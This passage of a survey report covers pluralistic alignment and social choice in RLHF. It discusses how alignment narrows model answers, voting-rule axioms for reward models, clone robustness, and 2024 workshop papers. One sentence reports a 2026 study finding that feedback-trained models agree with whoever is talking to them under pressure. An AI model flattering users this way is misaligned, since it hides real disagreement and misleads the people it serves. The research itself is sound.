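The distance grew in every row except GPT-3 on the personality test, where it fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 figures because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models. Nobody outside the company could confirm that the "before" model was the base of the "after" model, or how OpenAI had trained the latter.

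Training models to imitate example answers, without RLHF, also had this effect. The first Llama model's distance from American opinions was 0.38. Two descendants trained this way, Alpaca and Tulu, had distances of 0.41 and 0.52.

Most of the increase seems to come from models concentrating their answers on fewer options. Sorensen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and highest when it gives all the options equally often. The Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99, while Llama 2 13B's fell from 1.19 before alignment training to 0.51 after it. All the base models spread their answers more evenly than the Americans did.

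A further check supports this reading. The researchers shuffled each model's probabilities among the answers, which keeps the entropy but removes any information about what people think. For Llama 2 13B, shuffling raised the distance to American opinions from 0.37 to 0.51 in the base model and from 0.53 to 0.67 in the aligned model. The increase is 0.14 in both cases, so the aligned model's choice of answers apparently carried as much information about those opinions as the base model's, although its probabilities were far more concentrated. Gemma shows the same pattern.

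### Several views in one answer

A multiple-choice survey question makes a model choose one letter, even if it would normally discuss both sides. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) let models write freely. They asked 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, such as who is the greatest woman in history. For each question, they collected five answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and five from its aligned chat version.

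To measure variety, they calculated the fraction of all distinct word stems in two answers that appeared in both. This similarity rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model on controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on open questions. Length cannot fully explain the rise, although long answers on one subject may share more words by chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were only a quarter as long as the chat model's, but their similarity was higher, at 0.45.

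The chat model's answers varied less from one to the next. But its answers to controversial questions were also eleven times as long as the base model's. GPT-4 classified most of the base model's answers as taking one side and most of the chat model's as presenting both.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether alignment had removed useful material. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base model answer was and how much of its content the chat model's answer covered. Base model answers with a lot of uncovered content were mostly unhelpful. The researchers concluded that the apparent loss of diversity came largely from quality control and from combining several answers into one. In the 2024 framework's terms, the aligned models had lost some distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism.

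This helps someone who wants advice from a single answer, but not a researcher who uses the model in place of survey respondents, because people don't answer "both" that often. Lake and colleagues say that the earlier work on subjective questions concerns a different kind of diversity.

The study's evidence for Overton pluralism is also incomplete. Presenting both sides of a yes-or-no question may still leave out a reasonable answer. For example, a balanced discussion of banning cars from the city centre might never mention charging drivers a fee instead. GPT-4 also judged which opinions were helpful, so the loss of an unusual opinion could go uncounted if GPT-4 rated it unhelpful. The study covered two English datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

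A second experiment suggests that alignment mostly selects from what a base model can already write. Lake and colleagues gave the base model sample answers from the chat model and a summary of the answer they wanted. On the open questions, the closest of five attempts had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's answer, close to the average similarity of 0.34 among the chat model's own answers. The experiment does not show whether the right prompt could make the chat model produce the base model's full range of answers.

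### Similar answers from newer models

All the models in these tests are now out of date. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen from January 2025. They chose 100 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot and collected 50 responses to each from every model. A separate program turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing.

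In 79 per cent of cases, a model's repeated responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, a plot of the embeddings showed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

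A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, but those answer different requests and naturally have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter baseline of response pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In responses from 43 of the original models, the median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between different models.

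Some excess similarity remains. Depending on how the researchers identified ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61 per cent of pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and found an average similarity of 0.805 within a model, consistent with the original result.

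They rejected the description of two groups of metaphors, but the responses they found were hardly more varied. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the newer models' responses. In the original responses they re-examined, it appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Nobody yet knows whether people would do better. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so a group of human writers might favour the comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three prompts online, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

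This newer work measures similarity between models' responses, whereas the surveys measured opinions. Jiang and colleagues drew their 100 requests from a larger collection in which creative writing was the most common type, and models can use the same metaphor but disagree about euthanasia. The study also does not compare models before and after alignment, and it leaves open whether the similarity comes from pretraining data, alignment, memorisation or contamination of the training data. The before-and-after evidence on opinions therefore still rests mainly on multiple-choice tests of models released by early 2024.

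### Prompts, rewards and raters' mistakes

Variety also depends on the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, and all five increased the variety of the embeddings. The most effective ones told the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. With these, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers could classify fewer responses. In OpinionQA, telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's, but the model still represented some groups better than others.

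There are good theoretical reasons to expect training on human ratings to narrow a model's answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models' scores tracked the average rating less well where people disagreed or liked the responses about equally. A reward model may therefore score one of two equally good answers higher, and strong optimisation can then magnify the difference. Reward models also approximate Borda's rule, and Halpern and colleagues repeat a classic complaint that this rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that divide people.

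*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces part of the problem to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. That penalty combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\text{base}})-H(\pi).$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{base}})$ is high when the new model gives answers that were unlikely under the starting model, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the new model's answers are varied. Since one weight controls both, a developer who lowers it to let the model move towards better answers also weakens the incentive for variety. With separate weights, the developer can choose values that make the model give each of two answers as often as raters prefer it.

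In the paper's experiments, however, a setting between this one and standard training worked best. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the Anthropic dataset the paper used. If some of that disagreement came from mistakes, matching the proportions of raters' answers would preserve the mistakes along with the raters' values. Concentrating on the majority's answer would remove errors, much as a majority vote does.

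## 2024, the case for social choice axioms

If alignment training narrows a model to one answer, the rule that picks that answer matters a lot. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that grew out of the Berkeley workshop, argued that developers should choose this rule deliberately. It appeared two months after the roadmap, and ICML published the two together. The papers share no authors, and Conitzer and colleagues do not cite the roadmap, but both papers draw on DeepMind's work on consensus statements.

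Sorensen and colleagues had asked what a pluralistic model's answers should look like, while Conitzer and colleagues ask how a developer should turn conflicting human input into a decision about the model. They expect a principled method to be fairer and more widely accepted, and to miss fewer relevant facts because more kinds of people contribute.

### Who votes, on what and how

Social choice methods need a set of candidates to choose among. Nobody could vote sensibly on a network's billions of parameters, so RLHF usually asks raters to compare a few sampled responses. Conitzer and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as letting raters write the response they would like to see, or treating probability distributions over responses as the candidates. They add that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same answer to a controversial question, since any one answer omits considerations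 on some side.

Ideally, everyone the system affects would vote. Since that is usually impossible, a developer could choose a representative group using the methods developed for citizens' assemblies, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their votes. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. Developers had mostly recruited raters through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk.

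Feedback should be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. Free-text comments meet the first two conditions but were hard to use in training at the time. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would be natural and usable but would reveal nothing about their values. Conitzer and colleagues propose letting raters choose how they give feedback and training a model to convert it into ratings.

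The developer also needs a rule for combining the votes. Arrow's theorem, which Mishra had applied to RLHF, shows that every rule has drawbacks, but the choice still matters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

- 4 rank them A, B, C;
- 4 rank them A, C, B;
- 9 rank them B, C, A;
- 4 rank them C, A, B;
- 2 rank them C, B, A.

The Borda rule elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices, removes C and then elects A over B by 12 to 11. Pairwise majorities form a cycle in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest of these victories, which leaves B first.

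A developer can also change the rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues report that developers in many alignment projects keep only the majority's choice from each comparison before they fit the reward model, and treat the size of the majority as noise. The reward model then ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, which is Copeland's rule, instead of by Borda scores. For the 100 residents voting on cars in the city centre, this step alone would move the "no change" option from third place to second, above the ban.

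### Which axioms matter for a chatbot

Conitzer and colleagues advise against adopting every axiom that voting theorists have studied. One axiom that matters online is that nobody should gain by voting from several accounts. Another is independence of clones, which requires that adding a near-copy of an option not change which of the other options wins. Near-copies are common among a chatbot's sampled responses, though rare in elections.

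Strategic voting is also a risk. If two raters give a response 6 out of 10 and a third honestly gives it 3, the average is 5. The third rater can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0 instead. The median is 6 either way, so using the median removes the reason to exaggerate.

Other familiar democratic axioms may not suit AI. Anonymity requires everyone's vote to count equally, but a developer might want experienced raters to count for more. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether to allow this, and whether to correct for known biases in people's judgements. Correcting for them might bring feedback closer to what raters really value, but it might also discard real information or give a developer an excuse to remove inconvenient opinions.

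Combining yes-or-no judgments can cause problems, just as combining rankings can. Suppose a model should give an output only if it is both safe and helpful. One rater thinks an output is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both safe and helpful. A majority considers it safe and a majority considers it helpful, but only the third rater thinks the model should give it. A company that has raters vote on each criterion separately can therefore reach a different decision from one that has them vote once on the output.

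### Adding a vote to the training pipeline

One of their proposals is reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. In one version, several people rank the same responses, and an explicit voting rule combines their rankings before the reward model learns from them. In another, a model learns to predict each rater's scores from the rater's characteristics. The developer then simulates a representative sample of the population and combines the predicted scores with a welfare function. This second version resembles jury learning, but the result is used to train a language model instead of to classify a comment.

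A more radical proposal replaces training on rewards with a simulated election. Each time a user asks something, the system generates many candidate responses and many simulated voters, and returns the response the voters elect. With 100 of each, a single reply would need 10,000 predicted ratings. With a rule that elects several winners, the system could select, for example, three responses and merge them into a list of typical answers. The result would closely resemble an Overton-pluralistic response, although with the number of winners fixed at three, it would always list three answers, however many reasonable ones there were.

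Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the voters could be ethical principles instead of people, with each principle ranking responses by how well they satisfy it. This would suit Constitutional AI, whose written principles can conflict.

They also ask whether everyone should share one system. Each country could build a system from its own citizens' feedback, or a developer could collect feedback first and then group like-minded people together. However, separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and systems with different goals may conflict. A government whose decisions bind everyone may also need a single system. A steerable model could give each group its own answers without a separate system, but it would not help where one decision has to apply to everyone.

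The paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments. Its strongest argument is that developers already combine conflicting feedback, so they should at least know which rule they use to do it.

### Where the comparison with voting breaks down

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) examines how far the results of voting theory apply to RLHF. In both voting and RLHF, people state preferences between options, and the outcome determines behaviour that affects everyone. But because the two settings also differ, the paper adapts the standard axioms to RLHF before using them for analysis.

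An and Du take two of the differences from this paper. A ballot lists a few separate candidates, whereas a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses, many of them similar. The model that generates the responses also changes while developers collect feedback on it. Results such as Arrow's are therefore warnings about what to expect, but they do not establish what a particular system can do.

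Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model must generalise in three ways: from the responses people rated to new ones, from the prompts in the data to other prompts, and from the raters to the wider population. An election does none of this, because the winner is always one of the candidates on the ballot. The need to generalise led to violations of even the least contentious axiom.

### When every rater prefers the lower-scoring response

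If every rater prefers one response to another, any standard voting rule ranks the preferred response higher. A Bradley–Terry reward model that can give each response any score does the same, because it follows the Borda rule. Real reward models, however, calculate every score from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case of such sharing. A list of numbers $\phi(y)$, the features of response $y$, represents each response, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights $\theta$:

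$$r_\theta(y)=\theta\cdot\phi(y).$$

This describes a reward model built by keeping a language model's internal representation of a text fixed and fitting only a final layer on top. Ge and colleagues assumed that each rater's preferences also come from a weighted sum of the same features, so the reward model can represent any individual's view perfectly. With $n_{y\succ y'}$ for the number of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$, training picks the weights that minimise

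$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{y\neq y'} n_{y\succ y'}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(y')-r_\theta(y)\big).$$

The penalty $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{z})$ gives the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem covers any penalty that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. For every such penalty, some set of responses and raters makes the fitted reward violate unanimity.

An example constructed for this report shows how this happens. A reward model scores four answers to the city's question based on how far each would restrict cars and how clear it is. Of 100 raters, 80 want more restriction, 20 want less, and all like clarity. An answer's utility is its clarity figure plus its restriction figure for the 80 raters, and its clarity figure minus its restriction figure for the other 20.

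| Answer | Restriction | Clarity | Utility for the 80 | Utility for the 20 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1.78 |
| Charge a fee | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.79 |
| Change nothing, clearly worded | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.06 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 100 raters prefer the clearly worded case for no change to the plain one. But if everyone compares every pair, the Bradley–Terry weights are 0.79 for restriction and −0.58 for clarity. The reward model therefore penalises clarity, which every rater likes, and scores the clearer answer lower.

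The other five comparisons, which all split 80 to 20, cause this. A lead of 1.39 points fits an 80–20 split best. A restriction weight of 1.39 would give the fee that lead over no change, but it would also put the ban more than 4 points ahead of no change and predict nearly 99 votes in 100 for the ban. Only the ban has a high clarity figure, so a negative clarity weight brings its score back down. The unanimous pair cannot prevent this because its two answers differ so little that ranking them wrongly gives a loss of 0.72 per rater, compared with 0.69 for a tie. Giving the clearer answer a lead of just one point would require a clarity weight of 10, which would also add 10 points to the ban.

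The example also violates the second axiom that Ge and colleagues tested, pairwise majority consistency. Under this axiom, if pairwise majorities produce a ranking without cycles and some choice of weights can reproduce it, the reward should give that ranking. Here the majority ranking is the ranking shared by the 80, and weights of 1 on both features reproduce it.

Halpern and colleagues concede that thousands of raters will never all agree on anything, but argue that a method that can override unanimous agreement ignores the strongest possible evidence of consensus. The problem also remains when there is a little dissent. If one of the 100 raters preferred the plain wording, the clearer answer would have slightly less support and would still score lower.

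The more serious limit is that the theorem shows only that failures exist, and a developer would also want to know how common they are on real data. An and Du describe research on multi-winner elections that estimates how often voting rules violate axioms on realistic preferences. The same kind of estimate would be a useful test for reward models.

### Changing the rule

Ge and colleagues first tried training on majority preferences instead of individual ones. This achieves pairwise majority consistency but still violates unanimity. They proved that any rule that chooses a linear reward from the majority relation alone also violates unanimity. Such a rule treats a vote of 51 to 49 the same as a vote of 100 to 0, so it cannot give unanimous pairs priority.

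Their solution is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, another term for unanimity. It chooses only among rankings that some choice of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. At least one such ranking always exists, since any rater's own ranking qualifies. The rule keeps the rankings whose first response wins the most pairwise contests, then narrows them by second place in the same way, and continues down the list. In the example, it ranks the ban first, then the fee, the clearly worded answer and the plain one, as the 80 do.

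The rule satisfies both axioms and two more, which require that a response most raters rank first comes first and that the winner stays first if a rater moves it up. It is easy to check whether any weights can produce a given ranking by solving a set of linear inequalities.

This rule is harder to fit into existing training. Developers adjust a reward model in small steps to reduce a loss, while applying the rule means searching through rankings of a fixed set of responses. The rule also determines only the order of the rewards. Many sets of weights give the same order but different gaps between scores, and reinforcement learning depends on those gaps.

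### Larger reward models and better data

Using a more complex reward model does not necessarily prevent this failure. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate unanimity, as can neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards. Both can do so even with only two features and three raters.

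The proof for polynomials starts with two responses at the same point, so they must receive equal scores. It then positions enough other responses that only one polynomial of the permitted degree achieves the lowest loss, and that polynomial is linear. When the two responses move slightly apart, in a direction that every rater likes but in which the linear function decreases, the best polynomial barely changes and ranks them in the wrong order. For degree 2, the construction needs eight responses, and the number grows with the degree.

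The result therefore means only that for every size of reward model, there is some dataset on which it fails. A large enough model could still succeed on any given dataset. A model that could score every response separately would reproduce the Borda ranking, but developers cannot use one because it would have no basis for scoring a new response.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure by comparing the size of the weights to a budget. Fitting a comparison confidently requires large weights, but when raters disagree, large weights worsen the fit whichever side the model favours. Comparisons that are frequent, or that involve responses with very different features, have more influence over how the budget is used. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the failure can occur without disagreement if something else limits the weights. With a single rater, three responses and a weight vector of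 fixed length, the best fit can still reverse one of the rater's preferences.

This suggests changing the data instead of the rule. If the feature differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, then, under further assumptions, ordinary loss-based training of a linear reward provably respects unanimity. This guarantee covers even responses that nobody has compared, but pairwise majority consistency can still fail. The conditions are idealised and would be hard to meet with hundreds or thousands of features, but choosing or reweighting comparisons fits current practice much better than searching through rankings.

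Hollender and Kraiczy also adopt principles as voters. They think unanimity matters more in this setting, since three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness will often agree where thousands of raters would not. Violating unanimity here means that a response can receive a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### Near-copies on the ballot

The choice of responses can affect the result even without shared parameters. In the 23-voter example, C wins the Borda count by 25 points to B's 24. Suppose the sample also contains two paraphrases of C, and voters are about evenly divided between the three wordings. B beats C by 13 to 10, so each paraphrase gives B another 13 points, for a total of 50. Each wording of C gets about 11.5 points against each of the other two, for a total of about 48. B now wins, although no voter's preference between B and C has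 changed.

This matters because language models repeat themselves, as Jiang and colleagues found. The number of wordings of an answer in the sample therefore depends on the model's tendencies and the developer's filtering, and has little to do with what people want. Developers can remove exact copies, but near-copies are harder to identify.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a suitable requirement. For any tolerance $\delta>0$, there must be a distance $\varepsilon>0$ such that, when a new response is added within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one, no earlier response's reward changes by more than $\delta$ and the rewards of the two close responses differ by at most $\delta$. The paper proves that the standard Bradley–Terry method does not meet this requirement.

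The repair gives each response a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the sample. Paraphrases share a region, so each has a small weight. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{y\neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y}w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $P(y\succ y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$ and the last term keeps scores from growing without limit. If raters' preferences change gradually from one response to a similar one, this method is robust to near-copies.

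In the example, the three wordings of C would together weigh roughly as much as the original did, and C would win again. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance between answers. Two answers may differ by a single "not", and a measure that treats them as near-copies would make the method ignore the disagreement that matters most. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang note that a reward can also have good reason to change when the sample grows, since additional responses may correct an unrepresentative sample.

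### Judging answers and judging rules

The roadmap and the work on axioms both start from the complaint that RLHF hides disagreement, but they examine different things.

| | 2024 pluralism framework | Social choice programme |
|---|---|---|
| What it evaluates | A model's answers | The rule that combines people's judgements |
| What counts as success | The answers cover the reasonable views, reflect a requested one, or match a population | The rule satisfies chosen axioms whatever the raters prefer |
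| Typical evidence | Tests on a sample of questions | Proofs under stated assumptions |
| What it leaves open | Which views, perspectives and population to use, and how to train for them | Which axioms to require, who votes, and whether the trained model keeps the rule's properties |

The two papers also have much in common. The roadmap's jury benchmark uses a welfare function, and Conitzer and colleagues consider rules that return several answers or a probability distribution. Freedman, who co-wrote the position paper with Conitzer, designed her jury of reward models so that a developer can change the voting rule without changing how the system models individual raters.

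An and Du object on voting-theory grounds that pluralistic methods change the electorate but "do not, by themselves, resolve aggregation pathologies". For example, a reward model trained only on residents over 65 still has to combine their conflicting views, and it can split support between nearly identical options or override a preference that all the residents share. Giving each individual a separate reward model would avoid these problems, but most pluralistic methods work with groups.

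The objection also applies to the Overton window, even though the window has no single winner. The clone problem recurs if a survey splits the fee into a low and a high option and neither reaches the threshold of support. The 2024 framework has no axiom that rules out such a threshold.

An and Du slightly overstate the case when they list unanimity among the properties of the standard Bradley–Terry loss. The loss satisfies unanimity when every response can receive its own score, but Ge and colleagues had shown that this fails for linear rewards.

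Pluralists can reply that many questions need no single winner. Someone who asks whether to move abroad for a job wants to hear the considerations on each side, and ranking them perfectly would not produce a better answer. If the model presents all the reasonable options, pairwise majority consistency does not improve the response. The axiom may also seldom apply, because it requires nothing when pairwise majorities contain a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, for general preferences, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows.

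Unanimity still applies to a model that lists several answers, because the model has to choose how to word each one and should not choose a wording if everyone prefers another. Listing several answers also does not help when a system must act. If the city asks an AI system to set the charge for entering the centre, the system has to choose one amount.

Another objection is that a fair rule does not guarantee fair behaviour. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model can satisfy an axiom while the language model trained on it does not. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that models trained on human feedback tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, so a user may never encounter the disagreement that a pluralistic method preserved across the population. In its tests, two leading models both showed this problem when prompts put pressure on them.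 No axiom about combining ratings would detect it, because it arises in conversation, after the ratings have been combined.

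## The workshops of 2024

In the second half of 2024, three workshops discussed the questions that the roadmap and the position paper on social choice had raised. Some of the papers presented there directly combined the two approaches.

### Vienna and Santiago de Compostela

ICML 2024 in Vienna hosted a one-day workshop on 26 July called Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment. In their overview, the organisers criticised RLHF and similar methods for relying on assumptions about people that researchers reuse without checking (ICML, 2024). Their examples were the assumptions that people act rationally, give unbiased feedback, and all give similar feedback and hold similar opinions.

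Only the assumption of similar opinions concerns pluralism. Biased feedback would be a problem even if everyone agreed. If all 100 residents wanted the fee but each tended to pick the longer of two answers, a reward model would learn to reward length, and changing the voting rule would not help.

In their abstract, the organisers of the ICML workshop *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* said they wanted to hear from researchers in computational social choice, behavioural psychology and economics as well as machine learning. The call for papers listed nine topics, including preference aggregation, robotics and cognitive science. Lirong Xia, a specialist in computational social choice, was one of the seven organisers. Two of the four invited speakers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Ariel Procaccia, also worked on the subject. Hadfield-Menell had helped to prove the Borda theorem, and Procaccia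 later co-wrote the paper on near-copies. The other speakers were Tracy Liu of Tsinghua University and David Lindner of Google DeepMind.

The workshop had a panel and two poster sessions, and it accepted unpublished work of four to eight pages. The organisers told reviewers that they leaned towards acceptance unless a paper had glaring technical flaws or ethical concerns. Papers were therefore accepted for discussion, and acceptance is only weak evidence that their ideas were right.

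In October, the organisers of the Berkeley meeting held its successor in Santiago de Compostela, just before the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). SC4AI's *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2024 Europe* (2024) announced 12 plenary talks and three break-out sessions over two days. The whole meeting was about social choice. Its topics included reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, using voting rules to steer AI systems, and whether to have one standard system or many individual ones, a question that matters just as much to pluralists.

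### Vancouver

The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop took place on 14 December 2024 in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Its nine organisers included Mitchell Gordon, who had worked on both jury learning and the roadmap. NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* lists 42 papers with more than one author, and two single-author papers discussed below bring the total to at least 44.

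The keynote speakers included the philosopher Seth Lazar, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Michael Bernstein, who co-wrote *Jury Learning*. *NeurIPS Keynote* (Stone, 2025), a notice from Lazar's laboratory, describes his subject as the philosophical foundations for pluralistic alignment but does not summarise his argument.

Social choice was less prominent at this workshop than at the one in Santiago. Two of the papers discussed below adapt voting theory directly, and two more use social welfare functions. Many other papers were about training models, including some that fit reward models to individual users. None of the three organisers of the Santiago workshop appears as an author on the NeurIPS list, but Procaccia had a paper at the workshop, and one of the contributed talks presented a paper on social choice.

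Some papers questioned whether pluralism should be sought within a single model. In *Model Plurality*, Lu and Van Kleek (2024) argue for an ecosystem of models that differ meaningfully from one another, because they worry that similar models could reinforce arbitrary biases and make people's basic concepts more alike. To create these differences, they propose changes to data, architecture, fine-tuning and economic incentives. More models alone would not be enough, since Jiang and colleagues later found that models from different companies gave similar answers. Even a varied ecosystem may not help a user who consults only one assistant.

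### Who chooses the kind of pluralism

*Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two levels of decision. First-order choices concern how to define, measure and implement values. An example would be counting an answer as reasonable if 20 of 100 residents put it first. Second-order choices concern who has legitimate authority to make first-order choices, and through what process. The roadmap mostly addresses the first level, since it defines three forms of pluralism but leaves open whose values a model should serve.

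Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a developer advertises variety on minor matters to hide that its system serves one set of values. For example, an assistant could adapt its tone and examples to each resident but recommend the fee to all of them. To make this easier to detect, she proposes that developers publish "value cards" based on the parts of her framework.

She also argues that there is no single correct way to implement value pluralism. The conflict between Overton and distributional pluralism supports this, because a developer could claim to respect disagreement with either a model that lists all three options for the city or one that matches the residents' frequencies. She is less convincing when she argues that trying to make everyone converge on pluralism as a universal good contradicts pluralism itself. A person can be a value pluralist, and want every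 developer to be one, without claiming that only one value matters.

Kasirzadeh also co-wrote a workshop paper about who has authority over AI systems, with Aviv Ovadya leading its eight authors. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), as it is now titled, proposes levels for judging how democratically an organisation makes decisions. Companies had already experimented with public participation, as in OpenAI's "democratic inputs to AI" programme. On such a scale, a company that lets a public panel set the threshold for reasonable answers should rank above one that asks the panel for advice and then decides alone.

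Such a scale could expose some value-washing, because it measures who holds power as well as how varied a model's answers are. But it cannot replace a voting rule, because a panel with full authority over the threshold still has to combine its members' views.

### Which compromise people prefer

The roadmap's jury benchmark leaves inequality aversion, $\alpha$, for the designer to set. Jared Moore and Yejin Choi, who co-wrote the roadmap, later tested which setting matches people's intuitions. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares adding up the groups' utilities ($\alpha=0$) with multiplying them ($\alpha=1$). It uses the product, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, to represent contractualism, the view that a fair arrangement is one that everyone involved could agree to.

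Participants imagined that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The benefit could be lower costs, shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives. In one scenario, the proposals reduced the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts, in dollars:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
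| Proposal 2 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal 2, which does almost nothing for group 1. The product favours proposal 3.

Earlier philosophical debates had often relied on a few chosen examples. Moore and colleagues instead generated every scenario of this shape with benefits of 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed on 162 of 19,657. The main experiment used 18 of these and 11 on which the rules agreed, each with all four kinds of benefit. Participants, 102 in each condition, saw the numbers alone or with charts. One chart represented each proposal's total benefit as an area and the other represented the product as a volume. The percentages below show how often people chose each rule's recommendation:

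| Chart shown | Rules disagree: product's choice | Rules disagree: sum's choice | Rules agree: shared choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76 | 12 | 73 |
| Volume | 67 | 18 | 64 |
| Both | 73 | 11 | 76 |
| None | 54 | 17 | 42 |

Participants preferred the product most strongly when they saw the area chart, even though that chart displays the quantity that the sum maximises, so the charts are unlikely to have pushed people towards the product. Participants also preferred the product's choice to the choice made by a rule that maximises the worst-off group's benefit. They preferred it to the choice made by a sum with a penalty for inequality too, at every penalty size where the two disagreed.

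The result without charts is harder to interpret. Even when both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42 per cent chose it, and guessing would have given 33 per cent. Many of these participants may have struggled with the numbers. The wording could also have influenced the results in every condition, because the question asked for the "best compromise", and someone might call proposal 3 the best compromise but still think proposal 2 does more good. The participants were also all adults in the United States.

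Which proposal has the higher product also depends on where the scale starts, as with jurors' ratings. Moore and colleagues multiplied only the benefits. If every group already had 100 units and the rule multiplied the totals, proposal 2 would win by about 4.1 million to 3.4 million.

How often the choice of rule matters depends on the data. The rules disagreed in about 17 per cent of scenarios when benefits were drawn at random between 1 and 101, but in only 1.5 per cent of cases (1,521 of 98,694) built from *Value Kaleidoscope*. That paper had used the sum to weigh the values for and against an action. Moore and colleagues point out that even a small percentage can mean many decisions in an automated system.

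They also gave GPT-4 the scenarios, and it favoured the product even more than people did when the rules disagreed. On the main set of scenarios where the rules agreed, it was less reliable than people and beat chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. On randomly generated scenarios, it beat chance in every condition.

### Satisfying people in turn

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) cites both position papers and proposes a further form, temporal pluralism. A temporally pluralistic system reflects different people's values at different times, so a person who loses one decision can win a later one.

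Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes who often eat together. To judge a sequence of bookings $\tau$, the evaluator needs a function $U$ that reports how well each friend has done so far, a set of moments $t_1,\dots,t_k$ at which to check, and a function $W$ that combines the results:

$$\text{score}(\tau)=W\big(U(\tau_{t_1}),\,U(\tau_{t_2}),\dots,U(\tau_{t_k})\big).$$

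Here $\tau_t$ is the sequence up to time $t$. In the example, $U$ counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of restaurant, the checks come after every ten dinners, and $W$ multiplies the counts together.

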